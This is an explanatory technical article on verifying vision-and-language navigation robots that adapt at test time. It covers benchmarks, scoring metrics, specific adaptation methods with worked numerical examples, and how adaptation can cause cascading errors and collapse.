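# Verifying navigation robots that adapt during use, before they are deployed

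## What is a navigation agent that adapts at test time, and what would it mean to verify one?

An embodied navigation agent is a program that uses sensor data to steer a real or simulated robot through a space. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a much-studied branch of the field, a person tells the robot in ordinary words where to go, and the robot has to get there through a building that may be new to it. Developers train the agent on one set of buildings and then deploy it in others. Some agents keep adjusting their own parameters, prompts or stored memory after deployment to perform better in the building they are in. This is called test-time adaptation, and it makes the robot harder to approve because the agent in use differs from the one that passed the tests.

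### One instruction in an unfamiliar building

The usual form of the task comes from *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017). In one example, the robot has to go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, turn right at the end of the hallway, and wait "by the moose antlers hanging on the wall", without being told where the antlers are.

At each step the agent receives an observation, which is a camera image or, in most later work, a panorama of 36 views. It then selects an action, such as moving to a nearby spot. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the function that maps the instruction and everything observed and done so far to the next action. Its parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training has set. An episode starts with the instruction and ends when the agent selects a stop action or reaches a step limit.

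The stop matters because a robot that rolls past the antlers and into the bedroom has failed, even though it was briefly in the right place. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended that every navigation test require an explicit stop signal, so that an agent gets no credit for reaching the goal by chance.

In the original simulator, the agent can only stand at fixed viewpoints, on average 2.25 m apart, where panoramic photographs were taken. Each action moves it along an edge of a graph to a neighbouring viewpoint, and a typical route takes four to six moves. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this setup assumes the agent knows beforehand which places connect, travels between them without error, and always knows exactly where it is. The paper rebuilt the task in continuous space, where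 the agent can only move forward 0.25 m, turn 15 degrees or stop. A route then takes about 55 actions, and the agent can get stuck on furniture, which cannot happen on the graph. The paper's best agent reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in new buildings.

The choice between the two settings also affects how much an adapting agent changes. An agent that updates after every third action would update once or twice on a graph route and about eighteen times on the continuous version of the same route.

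### How researchers score an episode

Navigation error is the length of the shortest walkable route from where the agent stopped to the goal. Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which this distance falls below a threshold. R2R, the benchmark that came with the original task, set the threshold at 3 m, which allows an error of about one viewpoint. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still gives 3 m as the typical value. This is generous compared with the threshold Anderson, Chang and colleagues had proposed, which was twice the width of the robot's body, or 0.4 m for their 0.2 m robot.

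The same working group introduced success weighted by path length (SPL), which marks down successes that the agent reached by a detour:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c_i = S_i \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $c_i$ is episode $i$'s contribution, $S_i$ is 1 if that episode succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. The cap of 1 prevents an agent that stops slightly short of the goal from getting more than full credit.

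Suppose a test has two episodes. In the first, the shortest route is 10 m, and the robot travels 12.5 m and stops 2 m from the goal. This counts as a success and contributes 10/12.5 = 0.8 to the SPL. In the second, the robot passes within 1 m of the goal but stops 4 m away, so it contributes 0. The success rate is 0.5, the SPL is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the mean navigation error is 3 m. Researchers often add an oracle success rate, which counts an episode as a success if the robot came close enough to the goal at any moment. Here it is 1.0, and it differs from the success rate entirely because of when the robot decided to stop.

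*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL does not penalize an agent for turning on the spot, and that comparing SPL across datasets with very different route lengths is unsound. Neither SR nor SPL counts collisions. The 2018 working group listed contact with obstacles only as one of the auxiliary measures it encouraged researchers to report.

Four benchmarks recur in the work on adapting navigators:

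- R2R (Room-to-Room) has 21,567 step-by-step instructions, 29 words long on average, for routes on the viewpoint graphs of 90 real buildings.
- REVERIE, from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *REVERIE*, uses the same buildings but gives short commands about an object out of sight ("Push in the bar chair, in the kitchen, by the oven"); the agent must find the object and mark it, though not touch it.
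- R2R-CE is the continuous version of R2R that Krantz and colleagues built, with the 77% of routes that a simulated robot could really drive.
- GSA-R2R, from Hong, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *General Scene Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, has 150 buildings of 20 types with 600 instructions for each, enough for an agent to adapt to one place over a long run; *Towards Open Environments and Instructions* (2026) is a recent work that takes up the same task.

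Benchmarks of this kind are divided into splits. R2R reserves 61 buildings for training. Its "seen" validation split has new instructions in the same buildings, while its "unseen" validation split uses 11 other buildings and its test split another 18. The best agent of 2017 succeeded in 38.6% of seen episodes but only 21.8% of unseen ones, while people succeeded in 86.4% of test episodes. Agents have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues list a 69% success rate on the test split for DUET, a transformer-based navigator that many adaptation papers take as their starting point.

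A test building is "unseen" to an adapting agent only when the released policy first enters it. By its three-hundredth instruction in one office, the agent has 299 episodes of experience there. The 2018 recommendations already required researchers to measure and report any exposure to the test building before an episode, and an adapting agent's exposure grows with every episode.

### What counts as test-time adaptation

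Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model during use, based on the data or feedback it encounters. In *Fast-Slow Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Gao, Yao and Xu (2024) explain that ordinary supervised learning is impractical at this stage because no annotator is present to give the robot the right action at each step. They also rule out heavier retraining schemes on grounds of speed and privacy. The agent must therefore adapt from unlabelled observations and its own predictions, though some newer methods add a little human feedback, such as a yes or no on a single action.

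Test-time adaptation differs from both training before release and software updates from the maker. During training, the developer has many buildings, knows the shortest route in each, can compare the agent's choice with the correct one at every step, and can discard a bad result before release. A software update also changes a robot in service, but the maker can test the new version before sending it out, and every robot of that model can receive the same one. Test-time adaptation produces a version that exists on one robot, in one building, and usually controls that robot before anybody has examined it. The user may not notice the change. In the set-up of Hong and colleagues, the agent takes instructions and moves just as an ordinary one does, and only its internals change.

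### What verification and validation usually assume

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, while validation means showing that the requirements and the system fit the real use. A delivery robot might pass verification against the requirement "stop within 3 m of the goal in 70% of episodes" but fail validation if the person waiting for the parcel uses a wheelchair and needs the robot within arm's reach.

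*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) uses "validation" and "verification" more narrowly, and only about safety. Validation means that testing under disturbances has found no failure, or that the probability of failure is below some threshold. Verification means a proof of safety under all disturbances. The paper notes that both need a specification of the desired behaviour and a model of what the environment might do, and that for most realistic robots neither is available outside a narrow set of tasks and places. It calls the problem of verifying or validating an agent that keeps learning "an open question", and suggests that the traditional requirements may be "in direct conflict with many of the goals of learning".

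The conflict is easiest to see in the ordinary test procedure. An assessor runs the robot through hundreds of episodes, resets it after each, and computes an average. The average helps predict how the robot will perform next month because the same function will still be choosing its actions. If the parameters stay at $\theta_0$ and the history starts empty each time, the order of the episodes doesn't matter and every episode is evidence about the same policy. Most VLN benchmarks work this way, as Hong and colleagues observe. With adaptation switched on, the policy can change from one episode to the next, so the tenth episode is evidence only about the policy the robot had during that episode.

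### The adapting agent as a starting policy plus an update rule

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters at release. Let $D_k$ be the record of episode $k$: the instruction, the observations, the actions and any feedback. An update rule $U$ turns the current parameters and the new record into the next parameters:

$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, D_k), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

After two episodes the robot therefore runs on $\theta_2 = U(U(\theta_0, D_1), D_2)$, and after two hundred on a nest two hundred deep. (For agents that update in the middle of an episode, $k$ counts updates instead of episodes.) Hong and colleagues give a typical case of $U$:

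$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_E, \theta)$$

The memory bank $\mathcal{M}_E$ holds what the agent has encountered so far in building $E$, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that needs no labels, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Other agents keep $\theta$ fixed and only add to the memory. The same description fits them if $\theta_k$ includes both parameters and memory, since either can change the next action.

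The records $D_k$ depend on the policy, because the policy picks the route and the route determines what the camera records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Less, Adapting Better*, stress that this creates a feedback loop, in which a wrong update at one step changes which situations the agent meets next and so distorts the data for later updates. An image classifier, by contrast, receives the same next image even if it adapts badly.

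The same software in the same buildings can also end up performing noticeably better or worse depending on the order of its instructions. Hong and colleagues ran each adaptation method three times on the same instructions in shuffled order. In non-residential buildings, one method's success rate averaged 44.6%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

Verifying a frozen policy means checking that $\pi_{\theta_0}$ meets the requirements in every building within the operating domain, meaning the written conditions under which the robot may work. For an adapting agent, $\pi_{\theta_k}$ must meet them for every $k$ and for every stream of episodes that could occur in that domain. No test team can examine the adapted policies one at a time, because none of them exist before release and most never will. Verification must instead cover the starting policy $\theta_0$, the update rule $U$, and the developer's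 limits on $U$ together. Those limits specify which parameters $U$ may change, by how much, and how often, and when the robot goes back to $\theta_0$.

Verification has to cover the starting policy and the adaptation mechanism together, because the same mechanism can give different results with different policies. The agent that Hong and colleagues propose keeps a map of the building that grows across episodes. With one starting policy, the agent reached 56.8% success in residential buildings, slightly below plain DUET, which starts a new map in every episode. With another policy, which they had trained on complete building maps and additional routes, it reached 69.3%.

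Limits on adaptation can exist for reasons unrelated to safety. Gao and colleagues update only a few normalisation layers near the end of the network, because updating the whole model would take too much computation. This also reduces the set of policies an assessor must consider, though changing a few parameters can still have a large effect on behaviour.

### Freeze it or let it adapt?

The simplest way to avoid having to verify an adapting agent is to switch adaptation off, but a frozen agent can do much worse in new buildings. When Hong and colleagues tested a frozen DUET in their own set of buildings, its success rate fell from 69% on the R2R test split to 58% in residential buildings and 48% in non-residential ones such as cinemas and shops. When they also rephrased the instructions in the style of people who might work in or visit the non-residential buildings, it fell to 40%. A frozen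 policy keeps the behaviour that the assessor tested, but the test may be a poor guide to how well the robot will do in the building where it is deployed.

Adaptation sometimes recovers part of that loss. Gao and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% over DUET on REVERIE and R2R-CE. But on GSA-R2R, two standard adaptation methods made DUET slightly worse in residential buildings and 1.6 to 3.5 points worse in non-residential ones. Both methods use entropy minimisation, which makes a model more confident in its own predictions without any labels. With the rephrased instructions, the same methods improved DUET by 1 to 2 points. Whether adaptation helped or hurt depended on the place and the speaker, which a developer does not know before release.

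Gao and colleagues describe an "adaptability-stability dilemma" in which frequent updates let errors build up, while resetting to the original model before every instruction discards what the agent could have learned. A better update rule could ease this performance problem, but even a very good one would leave the assessor with a policy that nobody had tested. For example, an update that raises the success rate from 48% to 55% may also change how close the robot passes to a person on the stairs, which the success rate does not measure.

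## How do navigation agents change themselves during use?

The update rule $U$ may make one small correction per episode or add to a growing library of extra inputs for a network that never changes. Most published rules for vision-and-language navigation build on entropy minimisation, either alone or with human feedback setting its direction.

### Entropy minimisation

At every step the policy gives each available move a probability. The entropy of those probabilities is

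$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one move has all the probability, and largest when all moves are equally likely. Entropy minimisation uses $H$ as the loss, so each update makes the policy more certain. Calculating $H$ doesn't require knowing the correct move, so a robot can use it without labels. The method assumes that a more certain model is a more accurate one, an assumption that *Active Test-time Vision-Language Navigation* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out and then criticises.

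Suppose a robot at a junction gives 0.50 to the left corridor, 0.30 to the right corridor and 0.20 to stopping. The network computes these numbers from raw scores called logits, $z_i$, and the slope of the entropy with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i(\log p_i + H)$$

Here $H$ is about 1.03, and the three slopes are −0.168, +0.052 and +0.116. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts them, so the left corridor's logit rises by 0.168 and the other two fall. The new probabilities are about 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17.

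The calculation never used the location of the goal, so the robot is now a little more likely to reach a goal on the left, but also a little more likely to go wrong if the goal is on the right. Five such steps in a row raise the probability of taking the left corridor to 0.88.

Real methods change parameters inside the network instead of adjusting the logits directly. Those parameters also produce the logits at every other junction, so an update in the hallway can change when the robot stops in the kitchen. The updates are also much smaller than in this example.

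TENT, a widely used method from image classification, changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. An image classifier needs one update per image, but a navigator makes several decisions per episode, so developers have to choose when to update it. Gao and colleagues tried TENT with an update after every step and with averaged updates after every two, three or four steps. They also tried restoring the original model for each new episode. Ko and colleagues ran TENT with one update at the end of each episode. An assessor who knows only that a robot uses TENT therefore can't tell how often its policy will change, or whether the changes will carry over to the next episode.

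### FSTTA: fast and slow updates

Fast-Slow Test-Time Adaptation (FSTTA), which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to fit entropy minimisation to navigation. It changes only the last four layer-normalisation layers. Each layer has a scale and a shift for each of its 768 features, so FSTTA can adjust about 6,000 numbers in total.

The fast update happens every three steps. The agent computes an entropy gradient at each step but waits until it has three. It then looks for the directions in which the three agree:

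$$\nabla^{\text{fast}} = \sum_d \frac{1}{\lambda_d}\,\langle \bar g, u_d\rangle\, u_d$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the three gradients, the $u_d$ are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and $\lambda_d$ measures how much the gradients differ along $u_d$. Dividing by $\lambda_d$ gives more weight to directions where the gradients differ little. The method then rescales the result to the length of $\bar g$.

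For example, suppose there are only two parameters and three steps give the gradients (1.1, 2), (1.1, 0) and (0.8, 1), which average (1, 1). The gradients nearly agree on the first parameter (variance 0.03) but disagree on the second (variance 1), so the rule replaces (1, 1) with about (1.41, 0.04) and barely changes the second parameter. This filters out noise from single steps, but it doesn't detect whether the steps were right, because the gradients from three confident steps down the wrong corridor may also agree closely.

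The step size also varies by at most 10% above or below its base value, depending on how far the current disagreement is from a running average that the agent keeps across all episodes.

The agent makes a slow update every four episodes, using the parameters it saved at the end of each episode and the result of the previous slow update. It goes back to that earlier result and takes one step from there, along the directions in which the saved parameters varied most. A weighted average of the recent changes determines whether it moves forward or backward along each direction. With the published settings, the latest episode gets 90% of the weight and the one before it 9%, so the same four episodes in another order can produce a different policy.

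Three gradients can differ from their average along at most two perpendicular directions, so in a space of 6,000 parameters almost every $\lambda_d$ in the fast formula is zero and $1/\lambda_d$ is undefined. The running code needs an extra convention to handle these cases. Ko and colleagues re-implemented FSTTA because of a reported problem in the official code, while Wang and colleagues ran the released code and found DUET's success rate on REVERIE almost unchanged. An assessor has to examine the code that will run on the robot, because the published equations don't fully determine what it does.

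### Learning from whether the episode succeeded

*Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-Language Navigation with Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes FeedTTA, a method that adapts the agent using external feedback. After each episode, the agent receives a binary reward for success or failure. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to increase the reward, broadly by making the moves of successful episodes more likely. A regularisation step modifies the gradients so that the policy can keep learning without losing too much of what it had already learned.

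A person can give this kind of feedback without knowing the route, but has to give it after every episode. FeedTTA needed 3,522 answers, one per episode, when Wang and colleagues ran it on the unseen validation split of REVERIE.

ATENA, the method of Ko and colleagues, asks less often and keeps entropy as the quantity to adjust. After a success it lowers the entropy of the decisions in the episode, and after a failure it raises it. Before computing the entropy, it shifts the probabilities towards the move the agent chose:

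$$q = \lambda\, e_{\text{chosen}} + (1-\lambda)\, p$$

$e_{\text{chosen}}$ gives probability 1 to the chosen move and 0 to the rest. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value in their tests, the junction's probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. A unit step on the logits then raises the left corridor's probability to 0.58 after a success or lowers it to 0.42 after a failure. Without mixing, these would be 0.56 and 0.44, so mixing strengthens the effect of each answer.

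ATENA judges the whole episode as a success or a failure and applies that judgment to every move. If the robot makes four good moves and then turns into the wrong room, the update weakens its preference for all five. This is Wang and colleagues' main objection to episode-level feedback. They add that the update also reinforces any poor moves in a successful route.

The robot asks a person whether an episode succeeded only if the average entropy over the episode is above a threshold. For the other episodes, a small added network called the self-prediction head predicts success or failure from the agent's internal state. The head starts untrained at deployment and learns from the human answers and its own predictions. In a check on REVERIE, it labelled 216 of 757 failed episodes as successes. Each such error makes the robot more certain of moves that took it to the wrong place. No human answer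 corrects these labels, because the head is used only when the policy is fairly confident.

### FETA: one question about one move

Wang and colleagues' FETA replaces the verdict on a whole episode with a question about a single move, which it chooses in two stages after the episode ends.

In the first stage, FETA decides whether to ask. It divides each step's entropy by its maximum possible value, $\log |\mathcal{A}_t|$, where $|\mathcal{A}_t|$ is the number of available moves, and computes the standard deviation of these normalised entropies over the episode. A large standard deviation means the agent was much more certain at some steps than at others. FETA asks only if the standard deviation is above a chosen percentile of the values from the latest 150 episodes. The developers chose the 30th percentile for unseen buildings. Until it has 150 values, FETA asks after every episode.

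The second stage selects the step at which the normalised entropy $\hat H_t$ would respond most strongly to a change in the logits:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \left\lVert \nabla_{z_t} \hat H_t \right\rVert$$

Asking about the step with the highest entropy can have little effect, because when all moves are almost equally likely, the entropy is close to its maximum but its gradient is close to zero. The score is 0.19 for the junction with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and below 0.01 for one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. It is also low, about 0.06, for a junction with 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. FETA is therefore unlikely to ask about a move the robot was almost certain of, even when that move was wrong. Ko and colleagues show an episode in which the robot took a wrong turn with 98.1% confidence.

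The person answers yes ($r = 1$) or no ($r = 0$), and FETA takes one gradient step on

$$\mathcal{L} = |r - p_{\text{chosen}}|^{0.6} \cdot w \cdot H_{t^*}, \qquad w = +1 \text{ for yes},\ -1 \text{ for no}$$

The first factor is a fixed weight that grows with the disagreement between the policy and the person. For a move that had probability 0.9, the weight is 0.94 if the person says no and 0.25 if they say yes. The sign $w$ determines whether the update lowers or raises the entropy.

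At the junction, the weight is 0.66 for either answer. After a yes, a unit step gives probabilities of 0.54 for going left, 0.28 for going right and 0.18 for stopping. After a no, it gives 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22, so the robot would still go left. The answer also contains no information about which move was correct, and stopping gains slightly more probability than the right corridor only because it started with less.

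FETA computes this loss at one step but uses its gradient to update every parameter of the network. Although its learning rates are very small, at most $6 \times 10^{-6}$, it could produce a much larger set of policies than FSTTA, which updates only the last four normalisation layers.

In the simulator, a formula sets the answer to yes if the move shortened the walking distance to the goal or, for a stop, if the robot was close enough to it. Wang and colleagues compared this with human judgment on 90 moves, and the two agreed on 78.9%, so a robot learning from people would receive a somewhat different signal from the one in the main experiments. The people also needed the instruction and the full sequence of images from the episode to give their answers, which is a lot to expect of someone receiving a delivery.

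### Learning again from stored episodes

*Remember, Replay, Adapt* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes R²A, a method that stores episodes for which a person has reported success or failure. When a new instruction arrives, R²A retrieves the stored episode with the most similar instruction and another at random. It then makes a single update from these two and the episode that has just ended, before the robot starts moving.

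R²A also keeps the released policy $\theta_0$ on board and compares the current policy with it:

$$d_\theta(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a_k)}$$

For a stored episode $e$ of $L$ moves, $d_\theta(e)$ is positive if the current policy makes those moves more likely, on average, than the released policy did. The loss is $-\log \sigma(y\, d_\theta(e))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $y$ is +1 for a success or −1 for a failure. Minimizing it raises $d_\theta$ for successes and lowers it for failures, and the episode's weight in the gradient shrinks as this happens. For a success, the weight starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 once the episode's moves are twice as likely as under the released policy. If the weight didn't shrink, replaying one episode repeatedly could keep strengthening the same moves.

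A second term penalises differences between the action probabilities of the current and released policies. Each update uses at most three episodes, and the method computes the penalty only at the steps in those episodes. The penalty discourages drift at those steps but does not limit how the robot behaves elsewhere, such as in a stairwell that none of the episodes visited.

Unusually, the robot makes its policy after it receives an instruction, moments before it sets off. The instruction helps determine which stored episodes the robot uses, so two people who give the same robot different instructions may get different policies.

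### IDEA: a library of prompts and a fixed network

*Turning Adaptation into Assets* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents IDEA, a method that adapts the network without changing its weights. IDEA adds four vectors of numbers, together called a soft prompt, to the visual information that the network receives. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the network's internal signals in the new building resemble those it had during training.

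Before release, the developers run 128 training samples through the network and record the mean and spread of the signals at each layer. In use, IDEA trains a prompt to bring the current means and spreads close to the recorded ones, giving more weight to layers that strongly affect the choice of move. It stores the prompt with a description of the scene (the same kind of statistics, computed without the prompt) and the policy's entropy, as a measure of how far to trust that prompt.

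At every navigation step, IDEA looks for a mix of stored scenes that resembles the present one. It computes a weight $w_j$ for each, holding down the weights of high-entropy prompts, and applies the same weights to the prompts themselves:

$$P = \sum_j w_j P_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

IDEA then checks how far the signals are from the training statistics with the mixed prompt. If the difference is below 70% of what it is without a prompt, IDEA uses the mix without further training. Otherwise, it trains a new prompt, starting from the mix, and stores it. The library holds up to 32 prompts. When it is full, IDEA averages the new prompt with the stored prompt whose scene is most similar.

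This design could make verification much easier. If the library is fixed and the weights are never negative, every mixed prompt lies between the stored ones, so an assessor has a bounded set to examine. Hu and colleagues require non-negative weights when they state the problem, but their closed-form solution only makes the weights add up to 1. The code would have to keep the weights non-negative separately.

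They also tested libraries built elsewhere, after switching off the training of new prompts. A developer could examine such a library before release. However, on the unseen validation split of REVERIE, it raised DUET's success rate by less than one point, while full adaptation raised it by almost ten.

### Agents that change only their memory

An agent can also keep its network exactly as released and change only what it has written down about the building. The agent of Hong and colleagues, with its growing map, works this way. *User-Feedback-Driven Continual Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) describes this line of work as adaptation through accumulated experience and "memory-based updates". The rule is short:

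$$m_k = m_{k-1} \cup \{\text{new entries from } D_k\}, \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid I, h_t, m)$$

The memory $m$ is another input to the policy, alongside the instruction $I$ and the episode's history $h_t$. Its entries might be places on a map or, for an agent built on a language model, notes such as "the lift is behind the café". R²A has a memory too, but Ding and colleagues distinguish using past experience as an input to navigation from using it to train the policy.

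An assessor can read a map or a note, unlike a set of 6,000 normalisation parameters. But a robot that passed its tests with an empty map may later have to work with one built up over three hundred episodes, in which some entries are wrong or out of date.

### Adapting only when something has changed

A robot could also run the released policy by default and adapt only when it detects that the building differs from its training data. If the detector worked well, the ordinary test results would apply as long as it detected no difference.

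IDEA comes closest to this among the methods above, but its test is whether the mixed prompt removes at least 30% of the mismatch, however large the mismatch was to begin with. In a room that closely resembles the training data, the mismatch is already small, but IDEA will still start training a new prompt if the mix removes less than 30% of it.

FETA's threshold doesn't detect new surroundings either. It compares each episode with recent ones, so the share it selects depends mainly on the percentile developers choose. On REVERIE, it selected 2,475 of 3,522 episodes on the unseen split with the 30th percentile, and 519 of 1,424 on the seen split, where Wang and colleagues used the 70th. ATENA uses a fixed threshold, but it applies to uncertainty, and a policy can be wrong in an unfamiliar building even when its uncertainty is low. An assessor who wants to rely on such a trigger has to test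 it separately for missed changes and false alarms.

### What changes, and what that means for a verifier

| Method | What changes | When | Signal | What persists to the next episode | Is a reset possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT without reset | Normalisation parameters | After each step, every few steps or each episode | The policy's own entropy | The changed parameters | Yes, from a saved copy |
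| TENT with reset | Normalisation parameters | During the episode | The policy's own entropy | Nothing | Yes, automatic before each episode |
| FSTTA | Last four layer-normalisation layers | Every 3 steps and every 4 episodes | Entropy, and the path of past parameters | Parameters, saved states, running average | Yes, from a saved copy; the built-in return goes only to the last slow update |
| FeedTTA | Policy parameters | After feedback on an episode | Success or failure of each episode | The changed parameters | Yes, from a saved copy |
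| ATENA | Policy parameters and self-prediction head | After each episode | Success or failure, from a person or the head | Parameters and head | Yes, from a saved copy, with a new head |
| FETA | All policy parameters | After a selected episode | Yes or no on one move | Parameters and the last 150 entropy values | Yes, from a saved copy of the whole network |
| R²A | Policy parameters and outcome head | After the instruction, before the first move | Outcomes of the last episode and up to two stored ones | Parameters, head and stored episodes | Yes, the released policy stays on board |
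| IDEA | Library of up to 32 prompts | At any step where the mix fits badly | Signal statistics from training | Library and layer weights | Yes, by emptying the library |
| Growing map | Map of the building | During each episode | What the robot observes | The map | Yes, by deleting the map |

The parts of an agent that can change determine how wide a range of policies the evidence must cover. FSTTA can alter about 6,000 parameters, and IDEA with a fixed library and non-negative weights can only mix known prompts. FETA can alter the whole network, so any limit on its drift has to come from the size and number of its updates, or from a bound the developer adds.

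The timing of an update determines whether anyone can inspect it before the robot acts on it. FSTTA changes the policy while the robot is travelling, so a check would have to run between two steps. ATENA and FETA update it after the episode ends, which gives the robot time to test or reject the new policy. R²A also leaves time for a check, but a person who has just given an instruction has to wait while it runs.

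An assessor can tell from the signal who or what can steer the robot's learning. If the signal is entropy alone, the learning depends on the building, through what the camera sees and how the policy responds. If the robot also uses feedback, whoever answers can steer its learning too, so the written operating domain should specify who may answer, how often they may be wrong, and what the robot does when nobody replies.

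If nothing persists between episodes, an average over separate episodes is meaningful as long as the test includes the updates within each one. For all the other rows, the test needs streams of episodes that last as long as the robot's intended period of use, with the episodes run in more than one order.

Every method can be reset, but usually only if the developer has kept a copy of the original parameters. The copy must include more than the policy. If a developer restores FETA's network but leaves its 150 stored entropy values in place, the robot starts with the released policy but may select different episodes for feedback than it did on its first day.

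## How can adaptation make a navigator worse?

Adaptation can leave a robot navigating worse than it did when it was released. A single update rarely does much harm unless it leads to more bad updates or stays in the parameters after the robot has moved to a place the update doesn't suit.

### One wrong update leads to another

DUET and similar navigators take the move with the highest probability, so a tiny change in the parameters can change the whole route. Suppose the released policy gives 0.41 to the right corridor, which is correct, and 0.40 to the left one. If an update made in an earlier room shifts 0.01 from right to left, the robot goes left. Its camera then records the wrong wing of the building, and entropy minimisation makes it more certain of the moves it chooses there. Those updates can also change its choice the next time it reaches the two corridors. Wang and colleagues call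 this a cascading failure, their main reason for distrusting step-by-step updates from entropy alone.

The different TENT schedules that Gao and colleagues tried with DUET on REVERIE show how much harm passes from one episode to the next.

| Update schedule | Success rate, unseen validation (%) | SPL, unseen validation (%) | Success rate, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.98 | 33.73 | 52.51 |
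| Every step | 46.87 | 31.90 | 50.56 |
| Every 2 steps | 48.46 | 33.67 | 50.36 |
| Every 3 steps | 48.60 | 34.65 | 52.92 |
| Every 4 steps | 48.91 | 35.06 | 53.14 |
| Every step, with a reset before each episode | 47.55 | 33.99 | 52.61 |

The two versions that update at every step differ only in what they carry over between episodes, and carrying changes over lowers success on the test split by about two points. But updating every four steps without a reset did slightly better than resetting, so carrying changes over isn't always harmful. The effect depends on how noisy the updates are and how many accumulate.

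### Collapse onto a few answers

If bad updates keep reinforcing one another, the model can end up giving the same few answers to everything. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define this formally for classifiers. Let $Y_t$ be the true class at step $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ the predicted one. The model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is a non-empty set of classes $C$ for which

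$$\Pr(Y_t \in C) > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \lim_{t \to \tau} \Pr(\hat Y_t \in C) = 0$$

The classes in $C$ still occur, but the model no longer predicts them. For a robot in continuous space, which can only move forward, turn or stop, this could mean never stopping. The definition is harder to apply on a viewpoint graph because the available moves differ from place to place.

To find out what causes collapse, Hoang and colleagues analysed a very simple adapting classifier. It has two classes, each a bell curve on a line, with true centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier labels new samples itself and moves its estimate of each centre towards the samples that received that label. Let $d_t$ be the distance from its estimate of centre 0 to the true centre of class 1. Then

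$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0 \left( |\mu_0 - \mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1 - \epsilon_t} \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the update rate, $p_0$ is the true share of class 0, and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of samples labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. If the right-hand side is negative, centre 0 is drifting into the other class.

With centres 10 apart, equal classes, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, an estimate that starts in the right place ($d = 10$) moves $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 2.5 = 0.125$ towards class 1 in the first update. If the error rate stays at 20%, the drift stops at $d = 8$. But a displaced centre picks up more samples from the other class, which tends to raise the error rate, and at 30% the drift stops at $d = 7$. At 50%, the classifier labels everything 0 and the centre stops halfway between the classes.

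Doubling the learning rate $\alpha$ doubles the speed of the drift but doesn't change where it stops. A low learning rate therefore delays collapse but won't prevent it if the errors keep growing. The theorem doesn't prove that the errors will grow, because Hoang and colleagues set the error rate themselves by flipping labels in the simulation. Their condition for collapse is that the error rate rises fast enough to stay ahead of the drift.

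Small batches and unbalanced data make the errors more likely. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's signals using the mean and spread of the current batch. A single image gives a poor estimate of both. If nearly all the images in a batch show the same class, the estimate reflects that class instead of the new conditions. If a batch mixes several kinds of change, such as fog and blur, it produces a single estimate that suits none of them.

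The layers that FSTTA updates in DUET use layer normalisation, which works on one input at a time and so avoids this problem. But Niu and colleagues found that image classifiers with batch-independent normalisation can collapse too. Entropy minimisation worked on moderately noisy images, but on very noisy ones the network came to predict the same class for every image. As the network began to collapse, the gradients suddenly grew and then fell almost to zero. A collapsed model stays collapsed because the slope of the entropy, $-p_i(\log p_i + H)$, is zero once a single answer has all the probability, so entropy minimisation has no gradient with which to undo the collapse. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the only remedy at that point is to restore the original parameters.

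A robot normally receives one observation at a time, which is also a difficult case for image classifiers. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) ran two adaptation methods, including TENT, on noisy photographs with a batch size of one. A few early images produced very high losses, and after updating on them, the network soon gave every image the same label.

Collapse can also be too slow to show up in a short test. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a method built for changing conditions, 20 times over the same set of corrupted photographs. It made fewer errors than the unadapted model in the first few passes, but its error rate kept climbing and eventually exceeded the unadapted model's. They give the example of a surveillance camera whose lighting repeats each day. A robot in an office with large windows would also see its lighting repeat daily.

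### What newer single-sample methods have fixed

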